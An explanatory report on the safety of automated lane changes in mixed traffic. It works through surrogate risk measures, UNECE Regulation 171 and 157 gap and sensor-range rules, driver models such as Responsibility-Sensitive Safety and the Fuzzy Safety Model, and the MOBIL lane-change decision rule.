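# Safety of automated lane changes in mixed traffic

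## What an automated lane change involves and how its risk is measured

Moving into an adjacent lane is riskier than staying in lane because the vehicle has to control its speed and sideways position together while the vehicles around it move at their own speeds. *A review of vehicle lane change decisions in human–machine mixed driving environments* (2025), by Huang, Fang and colleagues, cites 240,000 to 610,000 lane-change crashes a year in the United States, with at least 60,000 injuries. These figures come from a 2009 government report.

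An automated vehicle uses software to steer and control its speed, whether or not a person must supervise it. These vehicles now change lanes by themselves in mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. The software has to predict what nearby drivers will do, and those drivers have to react to a car whose behavior may be unfamiliar to them.

### The manoeuvre and the vehicles around it

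When a car on a motorway changes lanes from behind a slow lorry, four vehicles matter. The car is the lane-changing vehicle and the lorry is the original leader. The car moves into a gap in the target lane, between the leader ahead and the follower behind.

The car can run into the back of the original leader if it speeds up to match the faster lane before it has pulled clear. It can run into the leader if it enters the new lane too fast. It can sideswipe the follower if the two vehicles overlap lengthwise as it moves across. If it gets in ahead but leaves the follower too little room to slow down, the follower can hit it from behind. *hia-gat* (2026), a model for predicting conflicts on US freeways, treats rear-end and sideswipe conflicts as the two main types there.

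Huang and colleagues call a lane change discretionary when the driver makes it for speed or comfort, for example to overtake a lorry. If there is no good gap, the car can stay in its lane. A mandatory lane change must happen by a certain point because the slip road ends, the exit is coming up or roadworks close the lane. Near that point, a driver may have to take a gap that looked too small half a kilometre earlier, so mandatory changes carry more risk.

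The vehicle then searches for a gap. *Why Studying Cut-ins* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides the lane change into preparation, when the vehicle stays in its lane and adjusts its speed until it has an acceptable gap, and execution, when it steers into the other lane. The paper marks four moments: forming the intention, starting to move sideways, crossing the lane line and finishing the sideways movement. Cameras cannot record an intention, so the start of preparation cannot be observed in recorded traffic. Preparation takes almost no time if the vehicle is already well placed.

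The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, sets out the visible steps of a lane change for systems that assist a driver in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The indicator comes on, the vehicle moves towards the lane line, crosses it and settles into a stable position in the new lane, and the indicator goes off. UNECE counts the crossing from when the front tyre passes the line until the rear wheels are fully over. The indicator must normally flash for at least 3 seconds before the crossing starts.

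If the gap in the next lane closes while the car is still in its own lane, the car stays there, and the system must alert the driver with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration. Abandoning the lane change halfway is harder because the car is occupying two lanes, and other vehicles may have filled the space it left.

A cut-in is a lane change into the space close ahead of another vehicle, but there is no agreed figure for "close". Lu and colleagues started with about 12,000 lane changes filmed by drones over German motorways and kept the 3,787 in which both vehicles were moving and the same follower was present throughout. Of these, 458 counted as cut-ins when the limit was 10 m between the two vehicles at the start of the sideways movement, and 1,395 did when it was 30 m. An earlier study had set the limit at 75 m. Estimates of how common or dangerous cut-ins are therefore depend on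 the limit the researchers chose.

### Who drives, and who starts the lane change

Regulation 171 applies to driver-assistance systems at Level 2 of the scale defined by the engineering body SAE International. These systems steer and control speed while a human driver must watch the road and stays responsible. From Level 3 up, the system performs the complete driving task within set conditions, and SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes avoiding crashes in that task. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request, but a driverless system (Level 4) needs no human fallback. If a Level 2 system misses a motorcycle in the target lane, the driver is responsible for catching the mistake, but nobody in a Level 4 car has that responsibility.

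Level 2 lane changes also differ in who starts them. In a driver-initiated lane change, the driver commands the manoeuvre and the system carries it out. In a driver-confirmed one, the system proposes the manoeuvre and carries it out only if the driver accepts. In a system-initiated one, the system notifies the driver and goes ahead. UNECE's 2024 text left the specific requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, marking them "reserved".

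In June 2026 the UN forum responsible for UN R171 adopted a further series of amendments, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the proposal extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to periods when the system does not ask for hands on the wheel. Norway's delegate objected that this may bring assistance too close to full automation. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, made a similar complaint in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). It argued that the driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does, but eye-tracking cannot detect whether a driver looking at the road is also thinking about it. UNECE acknowledges the same limit in its 2024 text. The objection seems strongest for lane changes, because a driver who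 did not ask for the manoeuvre has only the notice period to check the mirror.

The same forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

### The risk measures, worked through one cut-in

Suppose the car changes lanes at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), leaving 30 m between its rear bumper and the front bumper of a follower doing 120 km/h (33.3 m/s). The follower closes at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), so if the car signalled for 3 seconds first, the follower was about 47 m behind when the indicator came on.

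Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead over one's own speed:

time headway = gap ÷ follower's speed = 30 ÷ 33.3 = 0.9 s

Some researchers, Huang and colleagues among them, instead time the two vehicles past a fixed point, which adds the length of the car in front and would give about 1.0 s here. Headway does not depend on whether the follower is catching up. Time to collision does:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed = 30 ÷ 5.56 = 5.4 s

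Time to collision is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or path. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) traces it to a 1972 paper by Hayward, and sets it to infinity whenever the follower is no faster than the vehicle ahead. The measure therefore misses the risk when two cars travel a metre apart at the same speed. *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) had to leave it out because the vehicle in front was always faster in its lane-change data.

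Required deceleration is the weakest constant braking that still prevents contact:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) = 5.56² ÷ 60 = 0.51 m/s²

That is gentle, roughly what a car loses when the driver lifts off the accelerator. But the formula has the follower braking at once. Reaction time is the delay between the moment a driver could perceive the hazard and the moment braking or steering starts:

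reaction time = start of braking or steering − first moment the hazard is perceivable

During that delay the gap shrinks by closing speed × reaction time. With a reaction time of 1 s, it falls by 5.6 m to 24.4 m, and the required deceleration rises to 0.63 m/s². That deceleration is only just enough to match the vehicles' speeds without contact. A safe-gap formula that also requires spare distance at the end of braking gives a minimum gap of more than 30 m.

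Post-encroachment time works from what happened, with no forecast in it:

post-encroachment time = moment the second vehicle reaches a point − moment the first vehicle left it

The follower takes 0.9 s to reach the spot that was under the car's rear bumper when the car was first fully in the target lane. This post-encroachment time equals the headway because the follower, with a reaction time of 1 s, passes the spot before it starts to brake. As *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) points out, post-encroachment time needs no assumption about speed, direction or a collision course. It can be computed only after the encounter is over, so it is useful for judging recordings but not for deciding whether to change lanes.

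Gap acceptance concerns that decision. It is a driver's choice to take or refuse a gap of a given size, and the critical gap is the smallest one the driver would take:

accept if offered gap ≥ critical gap

A driver whose critical gap behind the car is 1.5 s rejects a 0.9 s gap, while a driver whose critical gap is 0.8 s accepts it. Drivers apply the same test to the space behind the leader. Critical gaps vary from person to person, so researchers estimate them from many choices to accept or reject a gap. The *Glossary* of the Highway Safety Manual, for example, defines an acceptable gap for turning or crossing as the one drivers accept 50 percent of the time.

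All these figures rest on the car holding 100 km/h after it has moved in. If it brakes at 2 m/s² because the leader has slowed, and the follower does nothing, the time to impact falls from 5.4 s to 3.4 s. One measure tests for something harsher still. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) uses an index that has both vehicles brake to a standstill at 3.3 m/s², the follower 1 s late, and takes the distance left between them:

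stopping margin = gap + (car's speed² − follower's speed²) ÷ (2 × 3.3) − follower's speed × 1 s

In the example, the margin is 30 − 51.4 − 33.3, or about −55 m. A negative margin means a collision. The table shows the margin for the same 30 m gap at three follower speeds.

| Follower's speed | Time headway | Time to collision | Required deceleration, no delay | Required deceleration after 1 s | Stopping margin |
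|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 1.1 s | infinite | 0 | 0 | +2 m |
| 120 km/h | 0.9 s | 5.4 s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | −55 m |
| 140 km/h | 0.8 s | 2.7 s | 2.1 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | −121 m |

Headway hardly changes across the three rows, but everything else does. The middle row is harmless by time to collision and a crash by stopping margin. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what the lane-changing vehicle will do next. Time to collision assumes it keeps its speed, while stopping margin assumes it makes an emergency stop.

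None of this covers sideswipes, because two cars side by side have no lengthwise gap to put into the formula. Huang and colleagues describe a lane-change version of time to collision, which divides the distance between the vehicles, in whatever direction, by the rate at which it is shrinking. A car 1.5 m to the side of its neighbour and drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s has a time to collision of 3 s.

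### Why researchers count near-misses

The risk of a manoeuvre is hard to measure by counting crashes because there are too few of them. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the US death rate for 2023 as 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles, or one death in about 79 million miles. If a fleet had driven 10 million miles without a death, that would be little evidence that it was safer than human drivers, since average drivers would probably also have had none. Minor and non-injury crashes are more common, but 30 to 40 percent of them are missing from police reports.

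Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, such as time to collision, to estimate crash risk from events that did not end in a crash. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) reproduces the usual pyramid of traffic events, with a few fatal crashes at the top and many ordinary encounters at the base. Researchers mostly count conflicts, in which two road users would probably collide if neither took evasive action. This approach works only if conflicts and crashes come from related failures, and *HERMES* (2026), another conflict-prediction model, is explicitly based on this premise.

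The US Federal Highway Administration tested how well traffic conflicts predict crashes at 83 city intersections with traffic lights, and reported the results in a 2008 brief, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*. Researchers simulated the traffic at each site, used software to count the conflicts, and compared the counts with insurance claims. Conflicts explained about 41 percent of the variation in crashes between sites (an R-squared of 0.41). This is a real but modest relationship, and a model using only daily traffic volume reached 0.68. The comparison is a little unfair to conflicts, because the simulations covered only the morning peak. The sites were also intersections, not motorways, although rankings by lane-change conflicts agreed with crash records about as well as rankings by all conflicts.

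The same study found roughly 20,000 simulated conflicts for every crash. That ratio is unreliable because the number of conflicts depends on the simulator. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) lists 85 conflicts from one program and 2,178 from another for the same intersection and morning peak.

Time to collision is the time left before a crash if nobody reacts. People nearly always react, so a low value is not itself a crash probability. The chance of a crash depends on how often the follower fails to brake in time, which the formula does not include. The same value can also mean different levels of danger, because the required deceleration is the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. At 2 s, a follower closing at 2 m/s needs to brake at 0.5 m/s², while one closing at 20 m/s needs to brake at 5 m/s², the threshold UNECE uses for a risk of imminent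 collision.

Researchers have not settled on a threshold either. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) uses 1.5 s, the value proposed with FHWA's software, while *Ozone* (2026), a platform for traffic data, maps events below 2 s. Li and colleagues note that many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. They conclude that these measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Statisticians can try to estimate a crash rate by extrapolating from the most extreme near-misses, but this requires assumptions about the tail of the distribution that are hard to check because crashes are rare.

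## How large a gap is safe: the calculation and the approval rules

Researchers mostly use time to collision and related measures to judge encounters afterward. Before changing lanes, a car needs a figure for how far back the follower must be. Engineers calculate it by adding three distances, and UNECE's approval rules for Level 2 and Level 3 systems use the same sum.

### Adding up the gap

Suppose a car at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) is about to move in ahead of a follower doing 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). The follower closes at 8.33 m/s. Until its driver brakes, the gap shrinks at that full rate:

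distance closed while reacting = closing speed × reaction time = 8.33 × 1.4 = 11.7 m

Then the follower brakes, and the closing speed falls steadily to zero. Its average during braking is half the starting value, which gives:

distance closed while braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 8.33² ÷ (2 × 3) = 11.6 m

The two vehicles are now moving at the same speed and the gap is at its smallest. If it had been only 23.3 m to begin with, they would be touching, so the rule adds a margin:

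remaining margin = car's speed × 1 s = 27.8 m

minimum gap = 11.7 + 11.6 + 27.8 = 51 m

Under UNECE Regulation 171, a Level 2 system must not force the follower to brake harder than 3 m/s² or let the distance between the vehicles fall below what the lane-changing car covers in 1 s. The calculation assumes the follower reacts 1.4 s after the car's front tyre crosses the lane line. This drops to 0.4 s if the car's sensors had the follower's full width in view for at least 1 s while the car was already moving sideways. With the 0.4 s reaction time, the minimum gap is 43 m.

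The 0.4 s starts when the tyre crosses the line, one second after the car begins to drift. Nobody brakes 0.4 s after a surprise, but the follower's driver can see the drift during that second. The follower comes 8.3 m closer in that time, so one that is 43 m back when the tyre crosses the line was 51 m back when the drift began. Both versions give the follower 1.4 s and 51 m from the first visible movement. The weakness is that the car's sensors can detect the follower but cannot confirm that its driver was looking. Experiments are needed to show how long real drivers take to react.

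The remaining margin is 27.8 m, more than half of the 51 m. A late reaction uses up this margin first, and at a closing speed of 8.33 m/s it lasts 3.3 s. In the table, the follower's speed stays at 130 km/h while the car's speed decreases. The last column uses the shorter gap and shows the longest the follower can wait after the line crossing before braking at 3 m/s² and still avoid contact.

| Car's speed | Minimum gap, 1.4 s | Minimum gap, 0.4 s | Latest start of braking |
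|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 39 m | 36 m | 12.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 51 m | 43 m | 3.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 74 m | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 107 m | 87 m | 1.3 s |

The minimum legal gap grows as the car changing lanes gets slower, but it leaves less allowance for an inattentive driver behind. If that driver looks down for two and a half seconds, a lane change at 100 km/h with the minimum legal gap forces them to brake at 1.6 m/s², which is mild. At 60 km/h, again with the minimum legal gap, they must brake at 4.9 m/s², almost the level at which UNECE considers a collision imminent.

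The cut-in from the previous section, with 30 m to a follower closing at 20 km/h, fails the rule, which requires 41 m, or 35 m with the shorter reaction time. The follower needed to brake at only 0.6 m/s² after a 1 s delay, but it would have ended up much less than 1 s behind.

All of this assumes the car holds its speed. If the system intends to slow down during the lane change, UNECE requires the calculation to include the deceleration and caps it at 2 m/s², except to avoid an imminent collision. Braking at that rate for 2 s raises the minimum gap in the example from 51 m to 62 m. If the vehicle behind has too little headway after the lane change, the system may not brake any harder for at least 2 s unless the road or other traffic makes it necessary.

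Carmakers have objected to the gaps required by UN Regulation 79, the older rule on steering equipment, which has a separate critical-distance formula for lane changes that the driver commands. According to a 2020 industry proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that formula ignored how vehicles respond to each other and required gaps that some traffic does not normally offer. The proposal would have let each manufacturer supply its own formula, provided it kept the safety principle.

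The objection has some merit. In a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h, one passes every 2 s, with about 51 m of clear road between them. Regulation 171's formula requires at least 27.8 m behind the car changing lanes, even when the follower is no faster. A car 4.5 m long that leaves this distance has 19 m in front, a headway of 0.7 s. So in busy but moving traffic the system must either wait for an unusually large gap or follow the leader too closely. Drivers often ease off to make room, but the formula cannot be based on that.

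UNECE's working party has started to loosen the rule at low speeds, where the gaps are tightest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the original Regulation 171 changes the follower-braking requirement for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a parallel amendment to the later version permits "alternative strategies" for slower lane changes. The working party sent both to a vote in November 2026.

### When the sensors find nobody

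A lane that appears empty to the sensors may contain a vehicle beyond their range. In this case, Regulation 171 requires the system to assume that a vehicle is approaching from the edge of the rear detection range at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. The system then applies the usual formula with the 0.4 s reaction time.

This turns the gap rule into a sensor requirement. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car may change lanes at 100 km/h only if its rear sensors reach at least 43 m, and at 80 km/h only if they reach 60 m. A car whose rear sensors reach only 50 m may not change lanes below 90 km/h, even if the lane looks empty. The sensors must still reach these distances after ageing and wear, because UNECE defines detection range that way.

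For driver-confirmed lane changes, UNECE adds 10 percent to the speed limit but still caps the result at 130 km/h. With a limit of 100 km/h and the car at 80 km/h, this raises the required range from 30 m to 37 m.

Level 3 systems face a stricter version of this rule. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers them on motorway-type roads at speeds up to 130 km/h, assumes a following vehicle travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h, up to 160 km/h. If the limit is 130 km/h and the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h, its rear sensors must reach 81 m, nearly twice as far as a Level 2 car's. The regulation has a table of minimum forward sensor ranges, from 46 m at 60 km/h to 150 m at 130 km/h, but the minimum rear range has to be calculated from the gap formula.

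The extra 30 km/h matters because people speed, and it matters even more on German motorways without a speed limit, where a following car may be doing 180 km/h. Suppose a Level 2 car at 100 km/h has sensors that reach only the minimum 43 m, and a car doing 180 km/h is just out of their range when the Level 2 car's tyre crosses the line. If the driver behind reacts after 0.4 s, the following car must brake at 7.3 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is close to the limit on a dry road. After 1 s it must brake at 12 m/s², which ordinary cars cannot do.

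UNECE has since partly fixed this problem for Level 3 systems. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can judge and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind. It also limits lane changes by heavy vehicles to roads where the target lane has a speed limit for every class of vehicle. The forum adopted the amendment by 37 votes to none.

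### The reference driver

Regulation 157 also covers situations where another vehicle cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle. The system must avoid every collision that a "competent and careful" human driver could avoid. UNECE therefore defined a reference driver, a model of an attentive human, as the standard for comparison.

The reference driver is not concerned by a vehicle in the next lane until it moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to judge that the vehicle is cutting in and another 0.75 s to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 s to build up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The driver regards the cut-in as dangerous only if the time to collision is below 2 s.

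In this model, the same two vehicles, with the follower at 130 km/h and the car ahead at 100 km/h, need a gap of about 11 m to avoid contact. The follower closes 6.3 m during the 0.75 s and 4.6 m while braking. Including the time the brakes take to build up raises the gap to 13 m, and adding the 0.4 s of judgement raises it to nearly 17 m. This sum leaves no margin, because it allows the two cars to end up bumper to bumper.

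The main text of the regulation has a still shorter distance for the automated system itself:

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Multiplying both sides by the closing speed turns this into the sum of a reaction distance and a braking distance, with 0.35 s and 6 m/s² in place of the human values. In the example, the sum is 8.7 m. The system must not hit the intruding car if the gap is larger than that when the car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the line and the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s.

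For one pair of speeds, the rules therefore contain gaps of 9, 13, 43 and 51 m. An automated car changing lanes must leave 43 or 51 m so that the driver behind can brake gently and still keep a one-second gap. The 9 and 13 m figures are the gaps at which an automated car, or an alert human driver, must be able to avoid a crash when someone else drives badly. Regulation 157 contains both kinds. For its own ordinary lane changes, a Level 3 system must leave the same distance as under Regulation 171, calculated with the same deceleration (3 m/s²), delay before braking (0.4 or 1.4 s) and remaining time gap (1 s).

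In Regulation 157, "preventable" describes the follower's ability to avoid a collision, not whether the lane change was acceptable. Confusing the two would be dangerous. A manufacturer could correctly show that a collision is "preventable" when a car changes lanes 15 m ahead of a faster follower, even though to avoid it the driver behind would have to brake on time, almost as hard as the car can, on a dry road.

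UNECE allows smaller gaps when a Level 3 driver has failed to take over and the car is looking for a place to stop, presumably because stopping in a live motorway lane would be worse. The follower may then have to brake at up to 3.7 m/s². If the car has signalled for 3 s and moved visibly sideways for 1 s with the follower in view, the calculation no longer includes the follower's reaction time. If the car is moving to a slower lane or the hard shoulder, the remaining margin is half a second. The gap in the example then falls to about 23 m.

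### Models that brake before the emergency

The reference driver is described as competent and careful, but it responds only in an emergency. Real drivers who see a car drifting towards their lane often lift off the accelerator before it gets there. Two other models are meant to include this early response.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Intel's subsidiary Mobileye developed, starts from the idea that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, but that it can follow rules which keep it from causing one. Its minimum distance behind another vehicle is:

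distance = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

Here v is the follower's speed, u the speed of the vehicle in front and ρ the follower's reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at a throughout its reaction time, which is the worst case, and then brakes at b while the vehicle in front brakes to a standstill at B. A separate formula gives the sideways distance that two vehicles need if they drift towards each other before correcting, plus a small buffer. The situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. If this happens in a cut-in, the follower must brake at b or harder.

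*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) uses a reaction time of 0.75 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s² for both vehicles. With these values, a follower at 130 km/h needs a gap of 86 m behind a car at 100 km/h. This is far more than Regulation 171 requires, mostly because the calculation assumes that the car in front may brake to a stop at any moment, as in the stopping margin of the previous section.

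The Fuzzy Safety Model is the work of Mattas and colleagues themselves, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Regulation 157 now offers it as an alternative to the reference driver. Its driver first checks whether the other car will arrive in the way at all:

sideways distance ÷ sideways speed < (gap + length of both vehicles) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 s

If the left side is larger, the follower will have gone past before the other car reaches its path, and it does nothing. Otherwise the model compares the gap with two distances. The larger one is enough for comfortable braking, the smaller one only for hard braking:

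safe distance = v × τ + v² ÷ (2 × 4) − u² ÷ (2 × 7) + 2 m

unsafe distance = v × τ + v² ÷ (2 × 6) − u² ÷ (2 × 7)

The reaction time τ is 0.75 s. The model subtracts a 2 m buffer from the actual gap and compares the result with the two distances. The risk score is 0 above the safe distance and 1 below the unsafe distance, and it changes linearly between them. "Fuzzy" refers to this sliding scale. The driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the score.

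A second score covers the case where the car in front keeps its speed and the follower is about to run into it. For a follower at constant speed, the safe and unsafe limits each equal the reaction distance plus the braking distance, assuming braking at 4 m/s² for the safe limit and 6 m/s² for the unsafe one. When this score is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus the score times 2 m/s².

In the running example, the first score rises from 0 at a gap of 139 m to 1 at 83 m, and the second rises from 0 at 15 m to 1 at 12 m. At 13.5 m the second score is about one half, and UNECE's model of a careful driver brakes at 5 m/s². At 51 m, which is legal under Regulation 171, the model already brakes at 4 m/s², but UNECE's lane-change rule assumes that the follower will need no more than 3 m/s². The follower can stay clear without braking at 4 m/s². But an automated follower that drove like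 the model would brake harder for a legal lane change than UNECE intended, and the vehicles behind it would have to react.

Mattas and colleagues tested all the models on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 99 cut-ins in which the time to collision fell to 5 s or less, and simulated each model driving the car that was cut in on. No crash occurred in the recordings, so all 99 were avoidable and a good benchmark model should not crash in any of them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided a crash every time, but the reference driver crashed in 9 cases and the short formula from the regulation's main text in 14. In those cases the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², because they started braking earlier.

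That is good evidence that anticipation matters, and that a system which only matches the reference driver could be worse than ordinary people. It is weaker evidence for the two top-scoring models, because every cut-in ended safely and a model that called everything avoidable would also have scored 99 out of 99. The reference driver may also have scored lower because Mattas and colleagues let it recognise a cut-in only after a fixed 0.72 m of extra sideways movement, whereas the 2023 regulation sets this distance at the sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 s. For a car drifting at 0.5 m/s, the fixed distance delays recognition by about a second compared with the regulation.

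Another test checked whether the models brake unnecessarily. It used 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes where neither vehicle changed lanes, so the models had no need to brake.

| Model | Cut-ins wrongly called unavoidable (of 99) | Unneeded braking (of 243,897 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula in Regulation 157 | 14 | 0 |
| Reference driver | 9 | 3 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0 | 786 |
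| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

The Fuzzy Safety Model's most obvious fault is that it braked unnecessarily in 6.5 percent of the pairs. Most of that braking was gentle, though, and the human drivers slowed at some point in 190,063 of the pairs, for whatever reason. The model's results also depend on what deceleration counts as comfortable. Mattas and colleagues used 3 m/s², while the regulation uses 4 m/s². With 3 m/s², the driver in the example would start to respond at 193 m instead of 139 m. They did not fit the values to data, and the 6.5 percent is not a reliable rate for the version in the regulation.

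Responsibility-Sensitive Safety braked far less often but much harder, because it either does nothing or responds fully. In one case the simulated car slowed by 25 m/s (90 km/h). Braking hard for a car that stays in its own lane endangers whoever is behind. The model also caused collisions in some simulated cut-ins where the other car drifted over slowly and the gap was small. The follower was fast enough to get past in time, but it braked and was still there when the other car entered its lane. The model's guarantee holds only if the vehicle in front brakes no harder than assumed. When the simulated leader braked harder than that at very high speed, the follower crashed.

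Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that using Mobileye's rules to sort scenarios is a slightly unfair test, because Mobileye intended them as limits on how a car drives. Pek, Zahn and Althoff take the rule-based approach further in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*. They turn the traffic rules of the Vienna Convention into formal logic and check each planned lane change against them. This also makes clear who would be liable in a collision.

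The Fuzzy Safety Model's greatest advantage for approval may be its sliding scale. Unlike with a yes-or-no model, an authority can use the scores to sort avoidable scenarios into easy, medium and hard, and then require some hard ones. None of the models shows how many crashes a system would prevent on real roads, because they classify situations without estimating how often each one occurs.

### Limits on the manoeuvre itself

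Regulation 171's lane-change rules are most detailed on the gap to the follower, but they also limit sideways movement, because a system can have enough space and still drive badly. The lane change may add no more than 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the road's curve already produces, and the total should stay within 3.5 m/s². Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. If the acceleration follows one full sine wave, a car needs at least 3.8 s to cross a 3.5 m lane within the 1.5 m/s² limit. Regulation 157 sets a target of 1 m/s² for Level 3 systems, at which the same movement takes at least 4.7 s.

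The system may signal for less than the usual 3 s if national law allows it and other road users still get enough notice. In the example, a follower that is 51 m back at the crossing was 76 m back when the indicator came on. The car may not signal for more than 7 s before crossing if national traffic rules forbid it. If cars kept their indicators on while waiting for a gap, drivers would learn to ignore the signal.

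No system may change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. On roads without a barrier between the two directions, the manufacturer has to show how the system recognizes such lanes. Where pedestrians and cyclists may use the road, the system must be able to change lanes without endangering them. If the camera that watches the driver's eyes temporarily can't see them, the car must stay in its lane.

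Regulation 157 also covers a danger that the follower formula leaves out. On a three-lane road, another car may move into the middle lane from the far side at the same moment. A Level 3 system must sense traffic at least 9 m to each side and use indicators and movement to determine whether a vehicle two lanes over is about to move into the same lane. If it cannot detect the indicators in some area, it may not start the lane change while a vehicle is there, unless that vehicle's path clearly does not conflict with its own.

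### Lane changes the system starts by itself

UNECE has gradually opened its rules to system-initiated lane changes. A 2018 amendment to Regulation 79 kept three categories of automated steering out of the regulation until specific provisions existed, including lane changes that the system proposes and lane changes that it starts (UNECE, 2018). In 2024, Regulation 171 allowed lane changes that the system proposes and reserved space for provisions on those it starts.

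Several versions of Regulation 171 exist side by side, and manufacturers can hold approvals under different ones. Amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). That year the forum also voted 41 to none to delete potentially misleading mentions of system-initiated manoeuvres, because its task force had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). Under the original text, then, a car may not change lanes on its own initiative.

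The amendments of June 2026 extend such manoeuvres beyond motorways, which suggests that the previous version already allowed them on motorways. A UN amendment binds countries only after they have had six months to object, so these cannot take effect before late December 2026. The text is still changing. Edits that GlobalAutoRegs lists from May 2026 would treat a driver as disengaged after more than 2 s and extend some motorway provisions to "highway-like" roads. China's expert objected that this category does not fit the Chinese road classification (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026), and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring.

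A separate regulation, which the forum adopted in the same month, covers systems that need no supervision. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. A global technical regulation on automated driving came with it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The global regulation belongs to a different treaty from the numbered ones, which the United States and China have both joined, but each country decides for itself whether to write such a regulation into its own law.

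The United States does not apply the numbered UN regulations. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design before sale. Those standards have not set a minimum gap for automated lane changes, so each carmaker chooses its own distance to the vehicle behind. It may have to defend that choice later, because the federal regulator can order a recall if a system turns out to be unsafe.

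China is following Regulation 171 closely as it writes a national standard for Level 2 systems. In January 2026 its representative asked the UN working party whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had done surveys or evaluations before amending it again. Norway's representative asked similar questions. The task force's chair replied that each new version was meant to add uses, not to fix safety problems in the previous one. The working party's chair said safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

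## How automated vehicles plan and carry out a lane change

The approval rules set the minimum gap a car needs to change lanes. The software also has to decide whether a change is worth making, forecast what nearby drivers will do, choose a path and a speed, and make the car follow them. Planners repeat these steps throughout the lane change, some of them ten times a second, because the driver behind in the target lane may speed up after the indicator comes on. As a result, the plan often changes before the car has finished changing lanes.

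### Deciding whether to change

Many traffic simulators and research planners use MOBIL, a rule that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007. The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". MOBIL compares each driver's acceleration with and without the lane change, and the car moves only if it passes two tests:

follower's acceleration after the change ≥ −b

own gain + p × (follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

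A driver's gain is the acceleration they would have after the change minus their acceleration without it, so a driver who has to brake has a negative gain. The old follower is the vehicle behind the car in its original lane. The limit b is typically 4 m/s² and the threshold 0.2 m/s². The politeness factor p usually lies between 0 and 0.5, and *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes it as a way to vary driver behaviour from purely egoistic to cooperative. The factor also lets a "pushy" driver behind a slow car induce that car to move over, because the old follower's gain counts in favour of the change.

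Suppose the car is braking at 0.5 m/s² behind a lorry and could accelerate at 0.6 m/s² in the next lane, a gain of 1.1 m/s². The new follower would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², and the old follower would gain 0.3 m/s². With p = 0, the car changes lanes because 1.1 is above the threshold of 0.2. With p = 0.5, the sum is 1.1 + 0.5 × (−2.5 + 0.3) = 0, so the car stays in its lane. The lane change passes the safety test in both cases.

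MOBIL needs a separate model of how drivers follow each other to supply these accelerations. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (d ÷ gap)²]

d = 2 m + v × 1 s + v × closing speed ÷ (2 × √(a × c))

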